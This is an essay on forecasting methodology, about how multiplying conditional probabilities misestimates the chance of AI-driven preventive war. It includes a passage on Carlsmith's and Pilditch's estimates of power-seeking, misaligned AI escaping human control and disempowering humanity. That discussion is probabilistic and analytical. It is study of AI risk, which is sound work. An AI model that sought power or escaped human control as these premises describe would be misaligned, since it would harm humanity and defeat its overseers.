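Now suppose that a forecaster ignores the two cases and judges each step separately, assuming only that AGI nears. A forecaster who judges well will give step two a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.62, and give steps three, four and five probabilities of 0.28, 0.43 and 0.081. Each number is a correct estimate of how likely that step is as judged today, but their product is 0.60%, less than a third of the true probability.

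The forecaster's 0.081 for step five is an average over all futures in which AGI nears, most of which are slow. But the leaders who must decide whether to attack are mostly in fast futures, because that is where the earlier steps tend to happen. Using the average for them is like using a bus's overall chance of running late when we already know that it is raining. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a similar point about people who forget to update their estimate for a later step on the earlier steps having happened.

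To get conditional values that correctly account for this, the forecaster begins each step by estimating how likely the fast case is, given the steps that have already happened.

| Step | Chance of the fast case before this step | Unconditional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 44% | 0.28 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.484 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.081 | 0.178 |
| Product | | 0.60% | 1.93% |

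Most of the change in the second column comes from step three, which is seven times as likely in the fast case as in the slow one. Once steps two to four have all happened, the probability of the fast case rises from 30% to 87%. The probability that leaders choose force is then 0.87 × 0.2 + 0.13 × 0.03, or about 0.178, more than twice the unconditional value.

All of these figures, including the 30% for the fast case, are conditional on step one. If step one has a probability of 0.6, the probability of an attack by the end of 2040 is 0.6 × 1.93%, or 1.16%. Someone who estimates today that there is an 18% chance of AGI nearing by 2040 with a sharp acceleration has to divide by 0.6 to get the 30%.

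For any two steps, a short formula gives the size of the error. Let *f* be the probability of the fast case, and let *A* and *B* be two steps that are independent within each case. Then

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*) + *f*(1 − *f*) × (*A* in the fast case − *A* in the slow case) × (*B* in the fast case − *B* in the slow case).

Multiplying the steps' unconditional probabilities gives only the first term. For steps three and five, the first term is 0.28 × 0.081, or 2.3%. The second term is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.17, or 2.1%, so leaving out the second term nearly halves the answer. Step four adds little to the error because its probability is almost the same in both cases. A shared cause therefore matters only if it makes a large difference to at least two steps.

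### When fast progress makes an attack harder

The second term of the formula can also be negative. If fast progress makes one step more likely and another less likely, multiplying their unconditional probabilities overestimates the chance that both occur.

A military option might work this way, because an attack takes time to prepare. Planners have to find the important sites, estimate how much delay destroying them would cause, and move forces into position. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that governments are too slow to develop methods of sabotage, and they could also be too slow to plan an overt attack.

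If step four has a probability of only 0.1 in the fast case and everything else is unchanged, the true probability of an attack, given step one, falls from 1.93% to 0.42%. The unconditional value of step four falls to 0.31, and the product of the unconditional values is 0.44%. The two answers are now almost the same, but only because the forecaster's errors happen to cancel. The forecaster has set step four much too high given the first three steps (0.31 instead of 0.147) and has set steps three and five too low. If the fast-case value of step four were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the true probability would be 0.23% and the product of the unconditional values would be 0.41%, nearly twice as high.

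Very fast progress could also lower the probability of step three. Delaney points out that China may be caught off guard if AI improves too quickly, and that the United States may never gain a decisive lead if AI improves too slowly. He also thinks a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's approach to AI will lead to superintelligence. If those doubters are wrong, the Chinese government might not become frightened until it is too late to attack.

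Delaney expects the middle course, an acceleration over months or years, to give China time to notice and respond. The risk of an attack could therefore be highest at an intermediate speed. To allow for this, a forecaster could divide the fast case in two. Suppose a third of it is so fast that step three falls to 0.3 and step four to 0.1. The probability of an attack is then 0.54% in the very fast case, 6.3% in the rest of the fast case and 0.06% in the slow case, and the overall probability falls from 1.93% to 1.36%. Whether the split improves the estimate depends on how much warning governments would get. METR's recent findings at Anthropic suggest that outsiders can learn about an acceleration while it is under way, though METR had the company's cooperation.

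### When the leading state expects an attack

Besides sharing causes, the steps are connected because a leading state that expects an attack may slow down, hide its work or protect its data centres.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, analyse this problem for military investments in general. They find that peace prevails if a rival can see an investment perfectly. A state knows that an investment large enough to shift the balance of power would provoke a preventive war, so it does not invest. War becomes possible when investments can escape detection. A state may then be tempted to build up its power in secret, so that its rival finds out too late to stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup.

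A credible threat of attack may deter the most dangerous bids for AI dominance from ever beginning, so a forecaster can't treat it simply as a reason to expect more attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that mutual assured AI malfunction will have this effect, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. In a mathematical model from RAND, states decide whether to accelerate by weighing the benefits of being first against risks that include a conflict between great powers.

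But AI differs from the investments that Debs and Monteiro model. Their result depends on a government choosing to shift the balance of power. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, describes large and rapid shifts caused by economic growth alone as rare. AI might be an exception, since private companies are building it mainly to make money. A threat against the US government would have to influence those companies too, and rivals can't tell from a commercial data centre whether its owner is also helping with a bid for military dominance. AI projects are also far from fully visible. Private development and limited visibility both make deterrence less reliable than in the transparent version of the model.

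The protections that a leading state chooses also affect the probability of an attack. Suppose that in the fast case it makes its computing power so hard to destroy that the probability of step four falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The probability of an attack, given step one, then drops from 1.93% to 0.80%. Suppose instead that it improves its defences against hackers and saboteurs but remains open to missiles. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A lagging state that could no longer rely on hacking or sabotage might be more willing to use missiles. If this raised the probability of step five from 0.2 to 0.3 in the fast case, the probability of an overt attack, given step one, would rise to 2.88%.

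A slowdown is harder to include, because the forecast and the behaviour have to agree. Suppose the leading state wants to slow down whenever it thinks the probability of an attack is above 1.5%. At 1.93% it slows down, which lowers the chance of the fast case to, say, 20% and the probability of an attack to 1.31%. The leading state then has no reason to slow down, so the estimate returns to 1.93%. The forecast is consistent only if the leading state slows down just enough to keep the risk at 1.5%, which in this example means a 23% chance of the fast case. Real governments don't calculate like this, but a forecaster should still check that the behaviour assumed at one step makes sense given the final risk estimate.

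Expecting an attack doesn't always make governments more cautious. Root begins with a game in which both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other does the same. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation even less stable. Patell and Guest mention that a frightened lagging state might instead develop AI more recklessly to keep pace. This could narrow the lead and make an attack less likely, but it could also lead to the fast case. Rendall and colleagues think AGI's effects on international relations are very hard to predict because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond.

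### Pilditch's critique of multiplied estimates

Similar problems arise in estimates of the risk that AI itself causes a catastrophe. In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a well-known estimate that multiplies the probabilities of a chain of premises. In *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, a forum post written for an essay competition, TD_Pilditch (2022) objects that multiplying a chain implies a single path from cause to effect. But a cause can have several effects, and an effect several causes.

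As a statement about mathematics, this goes too far, because correct conditional probabilities already allow for tangled causes. But the objection is a fair warning about how people choose those probabilities, as one of Pilditch's own examples shows. Suppose there is a 30% chance that building AGI becomes feasible, and an 80% chance that someone builds it if it is feasible. The product is 24%. Pilditch then adds the question of whether anyone has an incentive to build it, with a probability of 60%. If AGI is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is 90% with an incentive and 5% without one. The answer is now

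0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 17%.

Pilditch's estimate falls from 24% to 17% because the original 80% chance that someone would build AGI, if it were feasible, was too high. Pilditch attributes the error to leaving out a cause, but the new figures imply that this chance was 56%, and a simple chain of 0.3 × 0.56 also gives 17%. Thinking about incentives helped to correct the 80%, and the forecaster could then have gone back to the simple chain.

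Pilditch's alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes, and a computer calculates the overall probabilities from these tables. Pilditch uses a network of 11 events to estimate the chance that a misaligned AGI, one with goals its makers did not intend, causes an existential catastrophe. Whether a viable AGI design exists directly affects four of these events: whether anyone can build the AGI, whether its goals are misaligned, whether it can escape human control, and whether it has enough power to cause a catastrophe.

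The network gives a 1.68% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points. The chance rises to 5.32% if we assume that someone has built an AGI by then. Part of the rise comes from the shared cause, a viable design. Pilditch gives such a design a 65% chance by 2070, but it is certain if an AGI exists, and that changes the answers to several other questions.

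In this network, ignoring shared causes makes the estimate of risk too low, although Pilditch's warning that it makes people overconfident might suggest the opposite. A rough recalculation that multiplies the unconditional probabilities implied by Pilditch's central values gives only about 0.5%, a third of the network's estimate, because it counts the doubt about a viable design once for each of the four events. People who recognise that an AGI is dangerous also have less reason to build it, but this dependence only partly offsets the effect of the shared cause.

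### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to condition each estimate carefully. The forecaster still gives one number per step, but first imagines a world in which the earlier steps have happened. For step five, this means asking what the years before the decision were probably like, given that the leaders came to fear permanent domination and had a plan of attack. In the running example, the right answer is that progress had probably been fast. But few people could get from 0.081 to 0.178 by imagination alone, and readers can't tell from the final number whether the forecaster tried.

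Splitting the future into cases makes this reasoning explicit. With two cases, steps two to five require nine numbers instead of four: four probabilities for each case, and the probability of the fast case. But the forecaster can answer easier questions, such as how leaders would behave if progress were fast, and do the updating with arithmetic. Readers can also see where they disagree. Someone who accepts every figure in the table but gives the fast case a 60% chance can work out the new total (3.8%) in a minute.

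The weakness of this method is that it assumes the steps are independent within each case. Suppose that in the fast case the two states are equally likely to be very hostile or fairly friendly. Step three has a probability of 0.9 if they are hostile and 0.5 if they are friendly, and step five has a probability of 0.35 if they are hostile and 0.05 if they are friendly. The averages are 0.7 and 0.2, as in the original example, but the overall probability of an attack rises from 1.93% to 2.34%. The forecaster could add cases for hostility, but with two speeds and two levels of hostility there would be four cases and 19 numbers to estimate. A third cause with two levels would bring the total to 39 numbers.

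A Bayesian network can reduce the number of probabilities to estimate when each cause affects only some of the steps. If speed affected all four steps but hostility affected only steps three and five, a network would need 14 probabilities, or 15 if speed also affected hostility. The saving disappears when a step has many direct causes, because each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the size of the step's probability table. In Pilditch's network, the table for the incentive to build AGI has 16 rows and the one for the final catastrophe has 32. Most of the 32 follow from logic, since a catastrophe is impossible if any necessary condition is missing, but all 16 for the incentive require judgement.

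Networks can also make weak guesses look precise. Pilditch labels some values plausible placeholders that experts have not yet studied. The computer draws 10,000 sets of values for each year to show how uncertain the result is, but Pilditch also chose how widely those values could vary. Networks can become outdated quickly, too. This one gives only a 5.6% chance that someone builds AGI by 2043, and Pilditch later noted that several inputs had probably risen since the post appeared.

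Existing estimates can provide a starting point. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes how the MTAIR project incorporated Carlsmith's chain into a larger model. It explains that the chain suits this treatment because Carlsmith gives a probability and written reasons for each premise. Delaney's three claims would be suitable for the same reason, although someone would have to estimate how each claim's probability depends on the speed of progress.

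An ordinary Bayesian network can't represent feedback because its arrows can't form a loop. Pilditch leaves out effects that carry over from one year to the next and suggests a dynamic network as a possible extension. Such a network repeats the events for each period, so it could show fear of an attack in 2031 leading to better-protected data centres in 2033 and a weaker military option in 2035. It would need many more probabilities, and there is almost no evidence for estimating them. Models like those of Debs and Monteiro or Root include feedback directly, but they show which choices would make sense under given assumptions. Someone still has to judge how likely those assumptions are.

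For an estimate of AI-driven war, two or three cases based on the speed of progress are probably the best compromise. They capture the largest shared cause and are simple enough to check by hand. The forecaster can then change the probabilities of the cases or of step four to see how much a slowdown or better-protected sites would matter. A full network would be worth the effort mainly if experts could fill in its probability tables. They still disagree about the simpler question of whether a decisive lead is possible.

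## Why a long chain can come out too low

Overlooking a shared cause can make the product of five steps several times too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the problem is more fundamental, and he advises against estimating probabilities by multiplying steps at all. He described the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016, using a forecast about Donald Trump as his main example.

### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, put Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference website Arbital, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: a crowded early field, closer scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning out of the candidates, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame at the party convention. Silver gave him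 at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six stages at 50% multiply to 1.6%.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Two stages at 50% each remained, so by Silver's logic he had a 25% chance of being nominated. Prediction markets put the chance at 75%, and he won the nomination.

Trump's victory doesn't show that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in 2015 and criticises the 25%. If Trump had already passed four stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, and he should have had better than even odds at the last two. The comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because market prices also reflected how many delegates Trump had and which rivals were left. But that extra information probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 25% and 75%.

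Silver came to think that his first estimate was too low. He had already raised it to 12 or 13% by early January, before anyone had voted (Fortune, 2016). After Trump's victory, he admitted that he had made "a big mistake" by not basing his early forecasts on a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. In a passage quoted in a discussion thread, *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) agrees about the missing model and adds that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time.

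If the first four stages keep their 50% each and the last two together get the market's 75%, the total is 4.7%, three times Silver's estimate. To reach 12%, the first four stages would need a combined probability of 16%, or about 63% each. So if Silver's later view was right, he was also too pessimistic about the early stages.

### How the error arises

People often fail to condition on the earlier steps having happened, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds far less than watching one does. Silver knew he had to condition on them, but Arbital suggests that he was still picturing the Trump of 2015 when he thought about the spring of 2016.

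The same could happen to an analyst who thinks that AGI is overhyped and that Chinese leaders will never fear it. If AGI nears and those leaders do become frightened, the people who predicted both events deserve more trust about what comes next. To estimate step five of the war chain, the analyst has to imagine having been wrong about both. How much those errors should count depends on the subject. Someone who was right about AI progress is probably worth listening to about its next stage, but may know nothing about whether leaders would risk a nuclear war.

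People are also reluctant to give any step a probability near one. Arbital breaks the market's 75% into roughly an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. The 90% would have sounded reckless without a market price behind it. Readers who have learned that most people are overconfident may be especially tempted to lower such a number.

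Finally, an event can happen without passing through every listed step. Trump, for example, won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention. Likewise, an estimate of the chance of AI-driven war that uses only one chain leaves out every other way such a war could start.

Poor conditioning is probably the largest of these dangers for the five-step chain. A government that attacks to stop its rival from getting further ahead in AI almost certainly believes it is behind and has some plan of attack, so few such attacks could skip steps two and four. Missing routes matter much more in an estimate of the probability of any war that AI might cause.

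### What splitting does to the total

Five steps with a probability of 0.8 each give a total of 33%. If an analyst splits every step in two and gives each half 0.8 as well, because that still feels like a sensible figure for an uncertain step, the total falls to 0.8^10, or 11%, even though the analyst has learned nothing new. To keep the total at 33%, each half needs a probability of 0.894, the square root of 0.8.

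| Parts per step | Parts in all | Total if every part gets 0.8 | Probability per part that keeps the total at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 33% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 11% | 0.894 |
| 3 | 15 | 3.5% | 0.928 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.2% | 0.946 |

An analyst who refuses to go above 0.9 can't get more than 12% from 20 parts, whatever the evidence.

The parts of a step don't have to be equally uncertain. If step five as a whole has a probability of 0.2, the probability that leaders order an attack might be 0.21, and the probability that their forces obey might be 0.95. An analyst who kept 0.2 for the order and gave obedience a cautious 0.8 would get 0.16, which is too low because the forces would very likely obey.

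A preference for middling numbers can also make a total too high. In the running example, whose figures are invented, the chance of an attack by the end of 2040 is 1.16%. A forecaster who knew nothing and wrote 50% for all five steps would get 3%. In the example's slow case, the probability that leaders choose force is only 0.03. A forecaster reluctant to go below 0.1 for that step would raise the case's total from 0.06% to 0.2%. Yudkowsky's warning applies best to chains in which most steps are likely. If one or two steps are very unlikely, middling estimates may make the total too high.

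### Which steps of the war chain invite splitting

Step three is the easiest to split needlessly, because believing that a lead is decisive involves several other beliefs. An analyst might ask separately whether the lagging state's leaders believe each of three things: that AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent, that their rival is on course to build such AI, and that their own countermeasures would come too late. In the invented fast case, step three has a probability of 0.7. If the analyst instead gives each of the three beliefs a probability of 0.7, the step's probability falls to 0.34 and the chance of an attack falls from 6.3% to 3.1%.

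But leaders who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the others. Those who are convinced that a rival will soon be able to overcome their deterrent have usually made up their minds about countermeasures too. If the first belief gets 0.75 and each of the others then gets 0.97, the product is still about 0.7. The three questions help an analyst think about step three, and the analyst can answer them in notes and then give the step a single number.

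Step four has a similar problem. The lagging state's planners have to find the important data centres, get weapons through to them, do enough damage, and expect the damage to cause a delay of at least six months. Satellites can photograph large data centres, so finding them may deserve a probability of 95%. Most of the doubt is about the delay, and lowering all four probabilities to reflect it would count it more than once. Separating damage from delay is still worthwhile, since the evidence for damage is much better.

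A forecaster who expects AGI within a few years, thinks an international halt unlikely, and expects the American lead to last could reasonably give steps one and two 95% each. In the fast case, raising step two from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the chance of an attack only from 6.3% to about 6.7%. Most of the reduction in probability in the example comes from the later steps.

It is very hard to imagine giving step five a probability of 95%. Its probability is low mainly because an attack could bring nuclear retaliation. A critic can dispute that reason, but it concerns governments and weapons and has little to do with a forecaster's reluctance to assign high probabilities.

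### Carlsmith's estimate and Soares's objection

The best-documented dispute over the fallacy concerns Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically and permanently reduces the potential value of humanity's future. Carlsmith multiplied six conditional probabilities and got about 5%.

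Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the number was much too low. Later the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same six premises, and Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

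| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI that plans and understands power is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
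| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

Soares objects that an author who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%, so the estimate for a chain of *n* steps tends towards 1 in 2^*n*. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method. He also argues that if the first few surprising steps happen, some underlying force has probably caused them and will make the later steps more likely too.

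Carlsmith had already warned in his original report that people find it hard to imagine updating on earlier premises and hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. For the last reason, he called the result a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%.

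The agreement between Carlsmith's shorter and longer versions is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he had grown used to his six numbers and deliberately kept the two versions consistent. A good test would have someone fill in the shorter version without seeing the longer one.

He also restated the argument in terms of survival, with a 95% chance that humanity avoids the catastrophe. Soares points out that this doesn't help, because humanity survives in that version if any one of the premises fails. He offers a chain in which humanity survives only if every condition holds. Humanity must have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem must be fairly easy, and researchers must be competent and careful. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers, but uses them to show that an author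 can lower the estimated probability of either outcome by choosing which one has to satisfy a list of conditions.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might well survive without all three. He is right, and if we checked the war chain the same way, we would no longer treat an ultimatum as a required step. The comparison still supports part of Soares's point, since a forecaster who never builds the opposing chain may not notice how much the estimate depends on which outcome the chain leads to.

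Soares also ran a small test on himself. On the three-premise version his probabilities were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that his result on the six-premise version would be lower, and it was 69%. The extra steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, but his 77% is 72 points above Carlsmith's 5%. Splitting may lower Carlsmith's estimate more, because his probabilities are more middling, but most of the gap must come from their different beliefs about AI. Carlsmith says much the same in his replies to Soares, where he explains that he gives real weight to "no" at many points where Soares is more than 90% sure of "yes", and that these doubts accumulate.

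Carlsmith partly conceded the point on the fifth premise. He had been thinking of raising it, because loss of control may be more likely to spread in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Raising that premise from 40% to 60% would increase his overall estimate from 5% to nearly 8%. By May 2022 his overall estimate was above 10%.

The superforecasters' median probability for all six premises together was 1%, five times what their medians for the separate premises imply. They may have underestimated the links between the premises, but the gap could also arise because multiplying medians can give a different result from taking the median of each forecaster's product. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 90% and 10%, a second gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives both 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%, but the forecasters'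 own totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether their products differed from what they would have said directly, and their answers are better evidence of whether they underestimated the links than the gap between the medians is.

### Replies to the charge

Yudkowsky's other example was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death are one day revived. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) answers him point by point.

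Kaufman had stated in a footnote that each probability assumed all the earlier steps had gone well, and he had tried to picture what that implied. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a civilisation that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He saw only one main path to revival and gave the best alternative less than a 0.1% chance. He also wanted cryonics to work, so he was not looking for reasons to say no, and he had set a threshold for signing up before he built the model.

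He also concedes that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that unnamed causes alone gave a 75% chance of failure. He agrees that people can't fully adjust their beliefs to a surprise they have only imagined, and he counts this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

Kaufman mentions the conversion funnel as a case where the method works. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps. If 1,000 people visit a shop's website, 200 put something in the basket and 100 pay, then the two rates are 20% and 50%, and 10% of visitors become customers. Kaufman says such estimates do far better than guessing the final rate directly.

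The comparison supports forecasts of war less than it seems to. The shop measured its 50% among people who had already filled a basket, so the figure is already conditional. Nobody can observe a thousand governments that believed a rival was about to dominate them and had a plan of attack. A forecaster has to imagine that group, and this is the step where Yudkowsky expects people to fail. But Kaufman is right that two failures, one of which he disputes, are weak evidence of how often the method goes wrong.

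A more basic reply is that the chain rule always holds, so any mistakes must be in the inputs. For example, a forecaster might treat an optional step as required, or ignore what they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying is therefore not itself a fallacy. Yudkowsky's practical advice still applies to anyone who can't avoid those mistakes, although they may do no better by guessing the whole answer at once.

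Some events do need many things to happen. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. A forecaster should split that event into parts and get a tiny probability. He thinks a good chain includes as many separate conditions as the event really depends on, and no more. If one underlying fact drives several steps, it should be its own premise. For Silver's forecast, that premise might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner, with some probability left for his winning even if he wasn't. The fast and slow cases in the running example make the speed of AI progress a premise in the same way.

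### A chain that produces an alarming number

A more recent exchange shows that the error can also go in the other direction. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, and listed five ways humanity might escape destruction by AI. He gave them probabilities of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones had failed. Destruction requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

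He knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. He had explicitly conditioned each stage on the earlier ones, and he thought his stages were less closely linked than Silver's. He argued that a candidate who has passed three stages will very likely pass the rest, whereas a badly designed AI might still fail to kill everyone.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that saying "given the earlier stages" isn't enough. He objects especially to taking an outside view of each step, or relying on a general sense that such things are uncertain. In his parody, a forecaster estimates the chance that humanity survives each year of the next century. The forecaster knows nothing in particular about any year, such as 2093, and so gives each one 99%. Multiplying these yields a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

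The parody has a counterpart in forecasts of preventive war. Peace until the end of 2040 requires 14 years without an attack, starting in 2027. A forecaster who gives each year a 98% chance of peace gets a 25% chance of an attack over the whole period. At 99.9% a year, the chance of an attack is 1.4%. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 98% and 99.9%, and 98% can sound like a confident prediction of peace. The invented total of 1.16% corresponds to a chance of peace above 99.9% each year.

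Harms's criticism of Bentham's Bulldog is fair as an outside-view argument, but he still has to show which of the five numbers is wrong and why. He spends most of his reply trying to do that. For example, he argues that existing AI models look friendly only because they are too weak to do much harm. Whether or not he is right, that claim is about AI itself and could change someone's estimate of the second step.

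### When the charge is an argument

A critic who says a low estimate commits the multiple-stage fallacy may have found a mistake, or may simply dislike the answer. The critic has an argument if they can identify a step whose probability should be higher once the earlier steps have happened, or a route to the outcome that skips a step. They can then supply a better number and recalculate the total.

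A critic of the running example might think that the invented 0.2 in the fast case greatly understates how willing leaders facing permanent domination would be to attack. The critic might cite the Cuban missile crisis and propose 0.4, which would raise the probability of an attack by the end of 2040 from 1.16% to about 2.3%. A defender could answer that Kennedy chose a blockade. Both would be arguing about what frightened leaders do, and other readers could judge between them.

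Five steps and a small final number are little evidence that a chain's estimate is too low, since an attack by one nuclear power on another over computers may well be improbable. Estimates can also be too high, because people judge a detailed story more likely than its parts justify, and a short chain can leave out conditions that the outcome requires. Burdette and Demelash also concluded that war was unlikely, without multiplying probabilities, so the structure of a chain can't be the only reason analysts reach low estimates.

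The objection that a chain's total is too low is strongest when the chain has many steps with similar probabilities. Twenty steps at 90% each give a total of 12%, and at 95% they give 36%. Anyone who can't defend the difference between 90% and 95% at every step has no real basis for preferring either total. If a chain has five steps with very different probabilities, a critic usually has to argue about one or two of them.

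### How to detect the error

A reader can look for the following signs:

- *The probabilities are all alike.* Silver's six 50% figures were an extreme case. Delaney's 70%, 60% and 60% are also close together, though he used only three steps and his total of 25% is twice the 12.5% towards which Soares expects such a chain to drift.
- *A near-formality gets a large discount.* If planners have found the target, reached it and destroyed it, a further 20% reduction in case they don't report this to their leaders needs a reason.
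- *The author never describes the world in which a late step happens.* If the reasons given for step five would read the same in a discussion of present-day policy, the number is probably unconditional.
- *The same doubt appears twice.* If the worry that an attack might not work takes 30% off both step four and step five, the forecaster has cut the total by 51% for one reason.
- *Two neighbouring steps look more likely together than apart.* A reader can estimate them as a single step before looking at the author's numbers. If the author has 0.7 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.49, and the pair seems to deserve 0.65, at least one of the separate figures is too low.
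- *The opposite chain gives a very different answer.* A forecaster who gets 1% from the steps to war but would also accept a 98% chance of peace in each year to 2040 has two estimates, 1% and 25%, and needs to find out which set of numbers was careless.

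## Other routes to war, and why listing them can push the estimate too high

The 1.16% in the running example is an invented figure for the chance that, by the end of 2040, a lagging state, either China or the United States, attacks the country ahead of it. The leading state, or a country with no hope of winning the race, could also have a reason to attack because of AI. An estimate of the chance of any preventive attack over AI is too low if it leaves these out. But listing more routes can push the estimate too high, because people tend to give too much probability to possibilities described to them in detail.

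### An attack to keep a monopoly

Suppose one state builds AGI and its rival is about a year from doing the same. The state with AGI is far ahead but expects to lose its advantage, like the declining power in the usual account of preventive war. It might attack to stop the rival from catching up.

Across their three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash found war unlikely, but an attack more likely to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A separate RAND study examines what leaders would do if a competitor seemed about to win the race to AGI, and what they would do if they had won it themselves and then faced a challenge. Its author warns that the periods before and after AGI emerges could both be dangerous.

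Burdette and Demelash's general account of preventive attacks, quoted in Import AI, helps to explain the finding. They expect a state to attack when it thinks a large shift in power will leave it vulnerable to a hostile rival, and that force would be a worthwhile way to stop the shift. A state with a monopoly on AGI might find both easier to believe. It has seen what AGI can do, while a lagging state has to act on predictions about a technology nobody has built. The state with the monopoly also knows from experience which chips, sites and people such a project needs, which helps it choose targets. AGI might also have improved its weapons and defences, making an attack easier and retaliation less dangerous.

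There are also good reasons to doubt that a leading state would attack to keep its monopoly. A state that loses a monopoly usually ends up roughly equal to its rival, which is much less frightening than being dominated and may be too small a shift in power to justify a nuclear risk. The leading state also has more time to try other things. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Jacob Stokes, in the full CNAS report, considers what the United States could do if China got AGI first, and puts missiles and bombs last, after infiltration and cyberattacks. A country that was ahead could use the same milder methods and could also work faster to try to keep its lead.

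Much depends on how quickly a state can turn AGI into power. CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would still have to apply it to specific tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes fail. If the conversion takes three years and the rival is seven months behind, the monopoly will end before it produces much military advantage. The leading state would then have to decide whether to attack while it was still vulnerable to the rival's nuclear weapons.

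The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States didn't attack, partly because the monopoly was less useful than it sounded. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that an atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The United States also thought it had more time. Three weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA didn't yet know about it and still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. A state with an AGI monopoly could similarly miss its chance to attack because it didn't know how close its rival was to building AGI.

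This route needs its own chain. The following figures are invented, like the others in the running example.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| One state has AGI before its main rival, by the end of 2040 | 0.4 |
| Its leaders expect the rival to have AGI soon | 0.75 |
| They think losing the monopoly would put their country in grave danger | 0.5 |
| They have a military option that could delay the rival | 0.5 |
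| They choose force | 0.2 |
| Product | 1.5% |

The total is a little higher than the 1.16% for an attack by the lagging state, in line with Burdette and Demelash's ranking. But "relatively more likely" could compare either the total probabilities or how a state would behave once it was in each situation. In these figures, a state with a monopoly attacks with a probability of 3.75%. If monopolies were half as common, so that the top row fell to 0.2, that probability would stay the same, but the route's total would fall to 0.75%, below the figure for the lagging state. A forecaster who uses the finding should therefore consider separately how likely a monopoly is, especially if espionage and copying keep the two countries close together.

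### An attack by a country outside the race

The running example leaves out Russia, which Delaney thought might have more reason than China to attack. Russia also has the nuclear weapons to make retaliation dangerous. If its leaders believed that American or Chinese AI would soon make those weapons useless, they might attack before that happened.

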